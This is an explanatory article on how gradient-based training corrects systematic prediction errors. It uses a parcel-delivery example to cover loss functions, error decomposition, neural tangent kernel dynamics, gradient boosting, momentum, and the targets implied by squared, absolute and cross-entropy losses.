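# How gradient-based training corrects systematic errors, and when it cannot

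## Models, losses, gradients and two kinds of error

Gradient-based training is the standard way to build neural networks, from small forecasting tools to large language models. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the recorded answers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Some errors disappear quickly, but others remain however long the training runs, because of the model, the examples or the way the gap is measured.

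### From model to gradient step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Take a delivery company that wants to predict how many minutes a parcel will take. A very small model would be

$$f(x) = a + b \cdot \text{distance} + c \cdot \text{rain},$$

where rain is 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the parameters. A neural network is the same kind of object on a larger scale. In the standard form that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, set out, it alternates weighted sums of its inputs with a simple non-linear function, layer after layer. Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built, has 70 billion parameters, and its output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

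The loss is the number that training reduces. For the delivery model it could be the squared residual, where the residual is the observed outcome minus the prediction. If the model predicts 30 minutes and the parcel takes 40, the residual is 10 and the loss is 100. Language models mostly use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In both cases, training reduces the average loss over many examples.

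The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly and the rest stayed put. Gradient descent moves all the parameters the opposite way,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, *L* for the average loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A very small learning rate makes training crawl, and too large a one makes it overshoot.

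Computing the exact gradient for a single step requires a pass through every training example. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates it from one example, or a small batch, drawn at random. The estimate is noisy, but it equals the exact gradient on average and takes much less computation. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) compared four gradient methods and found that the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best results on new cases when computing time was the limiting factor. Their proofs cover models that are linear in their parameters and have convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so they do not apply to deep networks.

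Backpropagation computes the gradient in a network with many layers. A forward pass produces the prediction and the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first, reusing at each layer the results from later layers. One backward pass yields the slope for every parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues count the backward pass as twice the computation of the forward pass, so a full gradient takes about as much computation as three predictions. Estimating the gradient by changing Chinchilla's parameters one at a time would take 70 billion predictions.

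The core of gradient-based training is more than sixty years old. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described Adaline, a machine with sixteen switches for entering a pattern, another for the desired answer, and seventeen adjustable weights. The error was the desired output minus the weighted sum of the inputs, which the operator read as a voltage on a meter. The operator then changed every weight by one seventeenth of the error, up or down according to the signs of the error and of that weight's input. This brought the error on that pattern to zero, and the operator moved on to the next. Widrow and Hoff showed that this procedure amounts to steepest descent on the squared error, one pattern at a time. Engineers now call it the least-mean-squares rule. It could adjust only one layer of weights. The multi-layer machines of the 1960s had an adaptive first layer followed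 by fixed logic, as Widrow and Winter (1988) recount in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*. Backpropagation removed that restriction. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, said its advantage over earlier, simpler methods was its ability to create useful new features in the layers between input and output.

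### Truth, label and target

Discussions of training often run together three things that can each pass for the right answer. The ground truth is the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone has recorded it: here, the moment when the parcel reached the door. The recorded label is what the company's database holds, perhaps the moment when the courier pressed a button on a phone. The target is the prediction at which the expected error signal calls for no further change. Bottou and Bousquet write it as

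$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_{\hat y} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat y, y) \mid x\right],$$

that is, for each input *x*, the prediction ŷ with the lowest expected loss ℓ against the outcome *y*. In practice *y* is the recorded label. The ground truth appears nowhere in the formula.

Under squared error, the target is the average recorded outcome among cases with the same inputs. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) starts its proofs from this standard result. Other losses imply other targets. For example, a proper loss has its lowest expected value when the model reports the true probabilities. If every courier presses the button two minutes before reaching the door, the squared-error target is two minutes too low, and training moves the model's predictions toward that target.

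Adaline adjusted its weights to match the label it was given, whether or not that label was correct. An operator supplied the label by setting a switch, and a wrong setting would have driven the weights towards the wrong answer by the same arithmetic. Sometimes nobody can supply a correct label. Widrow and Winter describe telephone modems that train on their own decoded output because the receiver has no copy of the transmitted bits. An occasional decoding error pushes the weights the wrong way, but on average the adaptation proceeds correctly, and the labels become more accurate as the modem improves.

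### Random and systematic error

Suppose deliveries on one route average 30 minutes on dry days and 40 on rainy days. Each day's actual time is 5 minutes above or below the average for that weather, with equal probability. The company's predictor always predicts 30 minutes.

On dry days its residuals are +5 and −5, which average to zero. On rainy days they are +15 and +5, which average to +10. The 5-minute scatter is random error, which averages to zero over every recognisable set of cases. The 10-minute shortfall is systematic error, which recurs in a pattern and so does not average to zero over some recognisable set, here the rainy days. A single delivery is not enough to distinguish the two, because a residual of +5 may come from a slow run on a dry day or a quick run on a rainy one.

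The overall average residual can also be zero when systematic error remains. If it rains on three days in ten, the predictor is 3 minutes short on average, and raising its output from 30 to 33 brings the overall average residual to zero. But the predictor is still systematically wrong, now 3 minutes too high on dry days and 7 minutes too low on rainy ones.

A set of cases is recognisable here if information available at the time of prediction distinguishes it from other cases. If the company's model never receives the weather as an input, it can't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, and its best output for both is 33.

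### Where prediction error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet split the error that remains after training into parts with different causes. With the noise that no model can remove added in front, the expected loss on new cases is

$$L(\tilde f_n) = L(f^*) + \left[L(f_F) - L(f^*)\right] + \left[L(f_n) - L(f_F)\right] + \left[L(\tilde f_n) - L(f_n)\right].$$

Here *L* is the expected loss over the training distribution, the mix of cases the training examples come from. *f*\* is the best predictor from the given inputs, *f*<sub>F</sub> is the best one the model can represent, *f*<sub>n</sub> is the one that best fits the *n* training examples, and *f̃*<sub>n</sub> is the one at which training stopped. The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds exactly.

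| Source of error | In the delivery predictor | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The 5 minutes of scatter that the inputs do not explain | More informative inputs |
| Approximation error: what the model cannot represent | The formula has no term for rain | A richer model |
| Estimation error: too little data | The records hold three rainy days, all unusually slow | More examples |
| Optimisation error: unfinished training | The rain term has reached 6 of the 10 minutes it needs | More gradient steps |

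The amount of noise depends on which inputs the model receives. Under squared error, the lowest achievable average loss is the average variance of the outcome given those inputs. In the example, this is 25 when the weather is an input and 46 when it isn't, because the difference between wet and dry days then counts as noise too. Similarly, according to *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), the lowest loss that any model could reach on natural text depends on how much of the preceding text it receives.

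Approximation error can be perfectly systematic and still remain after any amount of training. In the smallest example, from Widrow and Winter, two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the desired output is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. A single Adaline divides its input patterns with one straight line, and no straight line separates the two agreeing patterns from the two differing ones. Whatever its weights, the Adaline therefore gets at least one of the four patterns wrong every time that pattern appears. Few logical functions of two inputs have this problem, but a single unit cannot compute most logical functions of many inputs.

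Widrow and Hoff measured the effect of too little data by hand. They drew the letters X, T, C and J on a 3×3 grid, made 100 noisy patterns by corrupting 10 percent of the positions, and had Adaline sort them into two classes. After slow training on all 100 patterns, it still got 12 wrong, through a mix of noise and the limits of a single unit. They then reset the weights to zero and trained on ten patterns picked at random, repeating them until the weights settled and further passes would have changed nothing. The machine then made 25 errors on the full hundred. Three more draws of ten gave 19, 20 and 28. Their theory predicted that the number of errors would rise by roughly the ratio of weights to training patterns. With ten of each, the predicted rise was 100 percent, and the average rise was 91.5 percent.

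More gradient steps on a fixed set of examples can therefore reduce only optimisation error. When there are few examples, more steps may even make the model worse on new ones, because a model that fits ten patterns more closely also fits their chance features.

Large language models blur the division a little, because they usually read most of their training text about once, and more steps then means more data as well. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly put unfinished optimisation and limited data into a single term. From their training runs they estimated the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

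$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a floor of 1.69, plus about 0.08 for the limited size of the model and 0.16 for limited data and training. Nearly nine tenths of the loss would then be noise. But nobody has observed the floor, which is extrapolated to an infinitely large model with infinite data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of formula to models that refine a whole passage in stages, whereas Chinchilla predicts token by token, and finds a higher floor. The floor may therefore depend on the method of prediction as well as on the text.

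A formula like this can show whether more data or more parameters would help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that extra data hardly helps when the model-size term is much larger than the data term, and the same is true of extra parameters when the data term dominates. For a real network, the sizes of these terms can rarely be worked out from theory alone. Many of the analyses that Jiao and colleagues review assume that the optimisation error is zero, and the review's main complete guarantees, which cover approximation, data and optimisation together, are for a specially structured network.

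### Three conditions for correction

Training removes a systematic error if three conditions hold. First, the model must be able to represent the correction. The delivery predictor needs the rain term *c*, or another way to represent the effect of rain. Second, the data must include enough deliveries on rainy days, with the weather recorded for each. Third, the error signal must compare the model's output with the quantity the company wants to predict. If couriers press the button from the van, the predictions will still be two minutes too short, even with a rain term and data from ten thousand rainy deliveries.

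## How a gradient step removes a systematic error

For each parameter, a gradient step adds up the residuals, weighting each one by how strongly the parameter affects that prediction. Errors in different directions cancel in this sum, while errors in the same direction accumulate.

### Residual times sensitivity

Take *n* recorded deliveries and write $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ for the residual on delivery *i*. Half the mean squared error is

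$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2,$$

where the half only saves carrying a factor of 2. By the chain rule, the slope of *L* with respect to a parameter θ<sub>j</sub> is minus the average of the residual times ∂f/∂θ<sub>j</sub>. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so one step changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

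The derivative is the prediction's sensitivity to the parameter, meaning how many minutes the prediction gains per unit of θ<sub>j</sub>. In Adaline, the sensitivity to a weight is that weight's input, so the operator needed only the error and the signs of the inputs. The formula holds for any model with a derivative. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same product of residual and sensitivity to analyse fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.

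The sensitivity depends only on the inputs, so positive and negative random errors get the same weight and cancel on average. A systematic error has the same sign every time its pattern occurs, so it remains after averaging.

The delivery predictor always predicts 30 minutes, which is 10 too few on rainy days, and in this example half of all days are now rainy. The prediction's sensitivity to its base level is always 1, so a gradient step changes that level in proportion to the average residual. Over 50 dry and 50 rainy days, the systematic error contributes 5 minutes to this average. The 5-minute scatter typically contributes 5/√100, or half a minute, compared with 5 minutes on a single day.

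Training on the same hundred days again doesn't remove that last half minute, because it is a fixed feature of those records and every pass pushes the parameters towards it. This is how the estimation error described above gets into a model.

### Outcome minus predicted probability

Models that output probabilities obey almost the same formula. A language model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for every token *k*, and turns the scores into probabilities by

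$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

If token *y* came next, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$. Differentiating with respect to one logit and changing the sign gives

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[y = k] - p_k,$$

that is, 1 or 0 for whether token *k* came next, minus the probability the model gave it. This difference takes the place of the residual, and a parameter's update is its average product with the sensitivity of the logits, summed over tokens.

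Suppose "cold" follows a certain phrase in 30 percent of passages, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The prediction is too low by 0.1 on average, so training raises the logit for "cold". Once the probability reaches 0.3, each passage still produces an error signal, but the signals cancel. Out of 100 passages, 30 push the logit up by 0.7 each and 70 push it down by 0.3 each, for a total of 21 in each direction.

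### Where the steps stop

Training on the full average stops changing the parameters when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every parameter } \theta_j.$$

This means that the average product of the residual and the prediction's sensitivity to each parameter is zero. If the model has an adjustable base level, the average residual is also zero, so the residuals are uncorrelated with each sensitivity. A rain term has a sensitivity of 1 on rainy days and 0 on others, so the average residual on rainy days must be zero.

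The condition covers only patterns that the parameters can produce. Suppose short and long routes are equally common, and rain adds 5 minutes to short routes and 15 to long ones. The company's model has a base level, a term for long routes and a term for rain, but no term for the combination of the two. When fully trained, it makes the following predictions.

| Route and weather | Average time | Prediction | Average residual |
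|---|---|---|---|
| Short, dry | 20 | 17.5 | +2.5 |
| Short, rainy | 25 | 27.5 | −2.5 |
| Long, dry | 40 | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| Long, rainy | 55 | 52.5 | +2.5 |

The average residual is zero over rainy days, over dry days, over short routes and over long routes, but the model is still wrong by 2.5 minutes in every row. No gradient step will reduce this error, although an auditor function that picked out long routes in the rain would expose it.

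### The delivery example step by step

Now give the company the two-parameter predictor

$$f = b + w \cdot \text{rain},$$

where *b* is the base time and *w* the extra time for rain. The sensitivities are 1 for *b* and rain for *w*. Each step therefore adds η times the average residual to *b*, and η times the average of residual × rain to *w*. Start at *b* = 30 and *w* = 0, use a learning rate of 0.5, and take exact averages so that the scatter drops out.

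At the start, the residuals average 0 on dry days and 10 on rainy ones. Half the days are rainy, so the average residual and the average of residual × rain are both 5, and *b* and *w* each rise by 2.5. At the second step, the residuals average −2.5 on dry days and 5 on rainy ones. The two averages are now 1.25 and 2.5, so *b* rises by 0.625 and *w* by 1.25.

| Step | *b* (also the dry-day prediction) | *w* | Rainy-day prediction | Mean squared systematic error |
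|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 35 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 33.125 | 3.75 | 36.875 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 33.125 | 4.53 | 37.66 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 31.64 | 7.35 | 38.99 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 30.22 | 9.64 | 39.86 | 0.03 |

The parameters approach (30, 10), where both systematic errors are gone. On the way, the dry-day predictions go from exactly right to more than three minutes too high in two steps, and their error doesn't fall below one minute again until step 15. The average loss falls at every step, so someone watching only the loss would not notice this.

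The dry days suffer because they share *b* with the rainy ones. A rainy-day residual raises both *b* and *w*, so it moves the rainy-day prediction by two units for every unit by which it moves the dry-day prediction. A dry-day residual moves only *b*, and so shifts both predictions equally. One step therefore turns the pair of average residuals into

$$\begin{pmatrix} r_{\text{dry}} \\ r_{\text{rainy}} \end{pmatrix}_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} r_{\text{dry}} \\ r_{\text{rainy}} \end{pmatrix} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r_{\text{dry}} \\ r_{\text{rainy}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

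The half is there because each kind of day makes up half the data.

Some patterns of error, called error modes, keep their shape under this operation and only shrink. They are the eigenvectors of the matrix. This matrix has two, with eigenvalues 1.309 and 0.191. At a learning rate of 0.5, a step multiplies the error in the first mode by 1 − 0.5 × 1.309 ≈ 0.345 and the error in the second by 1 − 0.5 × 0.191 ≈ 0.905. In the first, faster mode, both predictions are too low or both are too high, so every residual pushes *b* the same way and the error shrinks by about two thirds in a step. In the slower mode, the dry-day prediction is too high and the rainy-day one is too low, so the two pushes on *b* largely cancel and the error takes about seven steps to halve.

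The starting residuals, 0 and 10, are the sum of a fast part (4.47, 7.24) and a slow part (−4.47, 2.76). After *k* steps the dry-day residual is

$$r_{\text{dry}} = 4.47 \times \left(0.345^k - 0.905^k\right).$$

The dry-day predictions were right at the start only because the two terms cancelled. The fast term then shrinks toward zero and no longer cancels the slow one.

The same decomposition works for any quadratic loss. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that the initial error splits into separate components under gradient descent, and that a component with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. Training converges only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2 for every component, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate η. For the delivery model, the limit is about 1.53. The best fixed rate is 4/3, at which both components shrink to 0.745 of their size at each step,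 and the one with the larger eigenvalue overshoots and changes sign each time.

### Removing the rain input

Suppose the company now deletes the weather column and trains the one-parameter model *f* = *b*. Starting again from 30, *b* goes to 32.5, 33.75 and 34.375, and settles at 35. The average residual is then −5 on dry days and +5 on rainy days, and further training doesn't change either average.

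In the language of modes, both kinds of day now move the one prediction equally, and the matrix becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 0. The starting residuals (0, 10) split into (5, 5), which halves at every step, and (−5, 5), which has eigenvalue zero and never shrinks. The rainy-day residuals push *b* up exactly as hard as the dry-day residuals push it down.

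The 5-minute misses count as systematic only if the company still has weather records outside the model, because without those records the company cannot tell which days were rainy.

### From two kinds of day to a neural network

In a neural network, too, a step that corrects one case moves the predictions for others. Multiply each parameter's update by the sensitivity of the prediction at some input *x*, add over all parameters, and for small steps the result is

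$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta(x, x_i)\, r_i, \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a residual at *x*′ moves the prediction at *x*. For the delivery model, Θ is 2 between two rainy days and 1 between any other pair, as in the matrix above. Two inputs have a large Θ when the same parameters affect both predictions in the same direction.

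When a model outputs probabilities, the error that the kernel acts on is the outcome minus the predicted probability. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) expresses how one training example affects the prediction for another as the product of this error, the kernel between the two examples, and a matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this formula to fine-tuning language models, where it can be used to trace how training on one response to a question changes the probability of another response to it.

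The derivation takes three lines, as the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remark, but the object it produces looks hopeless to work with. It contains a sum over what may be trillions of parameters, it depends on their random starting values, and it changes as they change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which most of the difficulty vanishes. As the layers of a network grow infinitely wide, under a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed function that no longer depends on the random draw. It also stays constant during training. With squared loss and very small steps, each error mode then decays independently:

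$$f_t = f^* + \Delta^0 + \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, \Delta^i.$$

Here *f*\* is the function to be learned, *t* is training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), and Δ<sup>i</sup> is the part of the initial error in the mode with eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub>. The term Δ<sup>0</sup> is the part in all modes with eigenvalue zero, and it has no decay factor. In the one-parameter delivery model, Δ<sup>0</sup> is the permanent 5-minute error.

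Jacot and colleagues computed the first three modes for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and found eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode was almost constant, meaning an error of nearly the same size on every image. With a learning rate of 1, the error in this mode would halve in about 15 steps. The error in the second mode, which distinguishes some images from others, would take about 640. As in the delivery example, training removes a shared offset much faster than it corrects errors that differ between cases.

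They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a task where the whole initial error lay in the second mode. In the infinite-width limit, such an error shrinks exponentially and stays in that mode. The widest networks came closest to this behavior, while the narrower ones deviated more and, unexpectedly, converged faster. A separate experiment suggests why. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in networks of width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000, and a larger kernel has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

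Slow modes are often noisy, which is a reason to stop training early. Goh shows that when fitting polynomials, the slowest components are also the most sensitive to scatter in the data. Stopping early keeps out much of the noise, but it also leaves uncorrected any systematic error that lies in a slow mode. The model and the data determine which errors are slow to correct. For one common kernel, according to Jacot and colleagues, the slow modes are rapidly varying functions. In a problem Goh describes, where each pixel of an image moves towards the values of its neighbours, the slow errors are smooth and stretch across the whole grid.

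A proof for networks of finite width has to avoid circular reasoning. The kernel stays near its starting value if the parameters barely move, the parameters barely move if the residuals decay quickly, and the residuals decay quickly if the kernel stays near its starting value. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. The key step is to consider the first moment at which a parameter could leave a small region around its starting value, and show that this moment never comes. Zhu's first submitted version assumed the bound on parameter movement, but the final version proves it.

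The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the residuals decay exponentially if the network is wide enough. For 16 training examples with eight inputs each, the required width is between 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> and 5.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> neurons. A much smaller width would probably suffice, since networks of width 10,000 closely tracked the limit in the 2018 experiments. But the proof does not cover any network that people train.

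### When the features change

The more serious limitation is the fixed kernel. If the parameters barely move, the network can only reweight the features it had at the start. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) argues that a fixed-kernel theory cannot capture feature learning, the reorganisation of a network's internal representations during training. Theorists call training lazy when the kernel stays nearly constant and rich when the kernel changes substantially.

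To see how much this can matter, we can replace the rain effect *w* in the delivery model with a product of two parameters, *u* · *v*, as in a minimal two-layer network, and start both at 0.1. The prediction's sensitivity to *u* on rainy days is *v*, and its sensitivity to *v* is *u*. Both are tiny at first, and the slow mode has an eigenvalue of about 0.005. But each increase in *u* makes the prediction more sensitive to *v*, and the reverse. After a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.05, the rain effect is about 9.6 minutes and *b* is about 30.4. If the kernel were fixed, the same steps would bring the rain effect to only 0.3 minutes and leave *b* near 34.8. By the end of training, the eigenvalue of the slow mode has grown almost a hundredfold.

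The same model can also get stuck during training in a way the linear one cannot. If *u* and *v* both start at exactly zero, both sensitivities are zero, so neither parameter ever moves. The stationarity condition holds even though the model could represent the rain effect. Random starting values normally prevent this.

Larger networks also change their kernels in useful ways. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the effective kernel in the rich regime evolves towards the function to be learned, which can greatly reduce the data a network needs when its initial kernel suits the task badly. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier measurements of this change, in which the leading modes of trained networks turn towards the target. This speeds up the correction of the errors that are most common in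 the data.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that large learning rates strengthen the alignment. It studies the edge of stability, where the steepest curvature of the loss stays near the value at which gradient descent starts to diverge. It analyzes two-layer linear networks in detail and partly extends the analysis to one common non-linearity, so the mechanism in deep networks is still an open question.

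Whether a network trains in the lazy or the rich regime depends on how the starting weights, learning rate and width are scaled. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives both regimes from one simplified model. Under some scalings, the kernel's rate of change vanishes as the model grows, and under others the kernel changes by a finite amount during learning. The regime also depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the error term is no longer a linear function of the logits, so the exponential solutions for squared loss don't directly apply. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies conditions under which wide networks still remain lazy.

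*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the word "lazy". It argues that hidden layers as a whole keep changing in this regime, however wide the network is, and that earlier work missed this by looking at single neurons. The 2018 paper had already made part of this point, noting that each neuron changes less as width grows, but the collective change remains significant and lets the lower layers learn.

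*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists kernel regression as a solvable model, like the harmonic oscillator in physics. That classification seems fair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits kernel theory with explaining why wide networks can fit their training data and what determines how fast they do so, but not with explaining how practical networks form representations or transfer them between tasks.

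When features change, errors no longer decay at fixed rates, but for small steps the predictions still move by approximately the current kernel times the current residuals. If training converges, the residuals are still uncorrelated with every sensitivity, now measured at the final parameters. In the product model, *u* and *v* are nonzero by then, so the average residual on rainy days must be zero.

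### Fitting the residuals directly

Gradient boosting applies gradient descent to the predictions themselves, while a neural network changes its predictions through its parameters. Friedman (1999), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, treats the prediction for each training case as a parameter. Under squared loss, the direction of steepest descent is then the list of current residuals. Following that list exactly would correct the training cases without providing predictions for new ones, so the method fits a simple model, usually a small decision tree, to the residuals. It adds this model to the predictor, leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and repeats the process with the new residuals.

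For the delivery company, the first prediction is the overall average, 35, which leaves residuals of −5 on dry days and +5 on rainy ones. A tree with one split on the weather fits a separate value to the residuals in each branch, so after one stage the predictions are 30 for dry days and 40 for rainy ones. The dry-day prediction does not temporarily get worse, because rainy-day residuals cannot affect it. Programmers usually multiply each tree's output by a factor such as 0.1, and the correction then takes many stages.

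The method extends to any loss with a slope by fitting trees to the negative slope for each case. For classification with several categories, Friedman derives a negative slope equal to the outcome minus the predicted probability, which is the same expression as for a language model's logits. With absolute error, the trees fit only the signs of the residuals.

Cases that the classifier already gets right with near certainty have almost no residual, so they barely affect the next tree. Late in training, nearly all of the signal therefore comes from the remaining errors. Friedman reports that in earlier work, he, Hastie and Tibshirani could often delete 90 to 95 percent of the cases at a given stage without losing accuracy, which cut computation by a factor of 10 to 20.

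Boosting has a similar stationarity condition. At each stage, the algorithm selects the tree most correlated with the current error signal, and it stops making progress when no tree of the permitted kind correlates with that signal. With one split per tree, it leaves the 2.5-minute errors in the table of short and long routes, because a sum of such trees cannot represent the interaction between distance and rain. Trees with two levels of splits can represent this interaction, so they remove the errors.

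### Mini-batches and momentum

Training on small random batches changes the path the parameters take but not the average update. With one random day per step and a learning rate of 0.5, a dry day moves the dry-day prediction halfway to that day's time. A rainy day moves the rainy-day prediction all the way to that day's time, which is 35 or 45 minutes. A single run would not look much like the table of steps above, but averaged over many runs, the parameters of this linear model follow that table exactly.

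Even at (30, 10), single-day steps keep moving the parameters around the solution, because each day's scatter still produces a residual. Larger batches or a falling learning rate reduce this movement but do not shift its centre. Non-random batches do shift the centre, so a company that trains only on records from a depot in a dry region will miss the rain effect, however small its steps are.

Momentum gives the optimiser a memory of past gradients. At each step it computes

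$$m_{k+1} = \beta\, m_k + \nabla L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, m_{k+1},$$

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old motion carries over. In a slow mode, successive gradients point the same way and build up. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto work out the extreme case: under a constant gradient, the motion settles at 1/(1 − β) times the ordinary step, which for β = 0.9 is ten times as far. In a mode that overshoots, successive gradients alternate in sign and partly cancel.

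The gain from momentum depends on how unequal the modes are. Goh calls the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest the condition number, κ. With the best step size, plain gradient descent multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, and the best momentum setting replaces κ with its square root. For the delivery model, κ is about 6.9, so momentum lowers the factor from 0.745 to 0.447 in the long run. For a problem with κ = 10,000, it cuts the number of steps roughly a hundredfold. Optimisers such as Adam also change the modes' speeds, by rescaling each parameter's step separately.

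Momentum does not change the resting point. The parameters can stay still only if *m* is zero, and *m* can stay at zero only if the gradient is zero, which is the same stationarity condition as before. Without the rain input, *b* will still end up at or around 35 for any batch size, any β and any learning rate at which training converges.

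## What a loss function asks the model to predict

Without the rain input, the delivery model settled at 35 minutes because training with squared loss stops changing a prediction once the average residual is zero. Training on the same records with a different loss can lead to a different prediction.

### Mean, median and distribution

Suppose one delivery route includes a ferry. Delivery takes 20 minutes if the van catches the ferry and 70 if it doesn't. Sixty percent of vans catch it, and nothing in the model's inputs shows which ones will.

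Under squared loss, the slope of the expected loss at a prediction ŷ is

$$\frac{d}{d\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y - y)^2\right] = 2\left(\hat y - \mathbb{E}[y]\right),$$

which is zero only at the mean. Here the mean is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40 minutes, a time that no delivery ever takes.

Under absolute loss, |ŷ − y|, raising the prediction by a minute adds a minute of error on every trip shorter than predicted and removes a minute on every longer one. The slope of the expected loss is therefore P(y < ŷ) − P(y > ŷ), which changes sign at the median. Between 20 and 70 minutes, the slope is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training lowers the prediction to 20.

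| Prediction (minutes) | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 600 | 24 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 30 |

Cross-entropy needs a probability for each outcome instead of a single number. If outcome *k* has true probability $p_k$ and the model gives it $q_k$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

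The first term on the right is noise, which no prediction can change. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The target is therefore the whole conditional distribution, which here assigns probability 0.6 to 20 minutes and 0.4 to 70 minutes.

The useful target depends on the purpose. For planning drivers' hours, 40 minutes is the right figure, since a hundred trips take about 4,000 minutes in total. A customer deciding whether to wait at home learns more from the two probabilities.

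The target depends on the data as much as on the loss. Suppose the ferry runs as before, but the company deletes the records of half the fast trips and keeps all the slow ones. The records then contain three fast trips for every four slow ones. The mean rises to about 49 minutes, the median rises to 70, and the cross-entropy target for a slow trip rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

### Proper and improper scores

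Now let the model state a probability *q* that the van will catch the ferry, and let *a* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With a proper loss, the best report is the true probability *p*. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give three examples: the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy for two outcomes, the spherical score, and the Brier score, (*a* − *q*)². For the Brier score, the expected loss is

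$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

so any departure from *p* raises it.

The absolute difference |*a* − *q*| is improper. Its expected value, *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*, is a straight line in *q*, so it is lowest at one end. When *p* is above one half, the best report is 1. For the ferry, the honest report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.48, while a false claim of certainty has an expected loss of 0.40. Under the Brier score, the expected losses are 0.24 and 0.40. The report that minimizes the expected absolute difference is again the median, which for a list of zeros and ones is whichever value is more common.

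The model and the optimiser also affect whether a model trained on a proper loss learns the true probabilities and is therefore calibrated. The true probabilities here are those of the recorded outcome, which for a language model is a piece of text.

### The distribution of text

The next-token loss is cross-entropy, so its target is the distribution of what people write after a given passage. If 70 percent of the training passages about smashed mirrors continue with a claim that bad luck will follow, the target probability of that continuation is 0.7. A model that assigned it a lower probability would have a higher loss.

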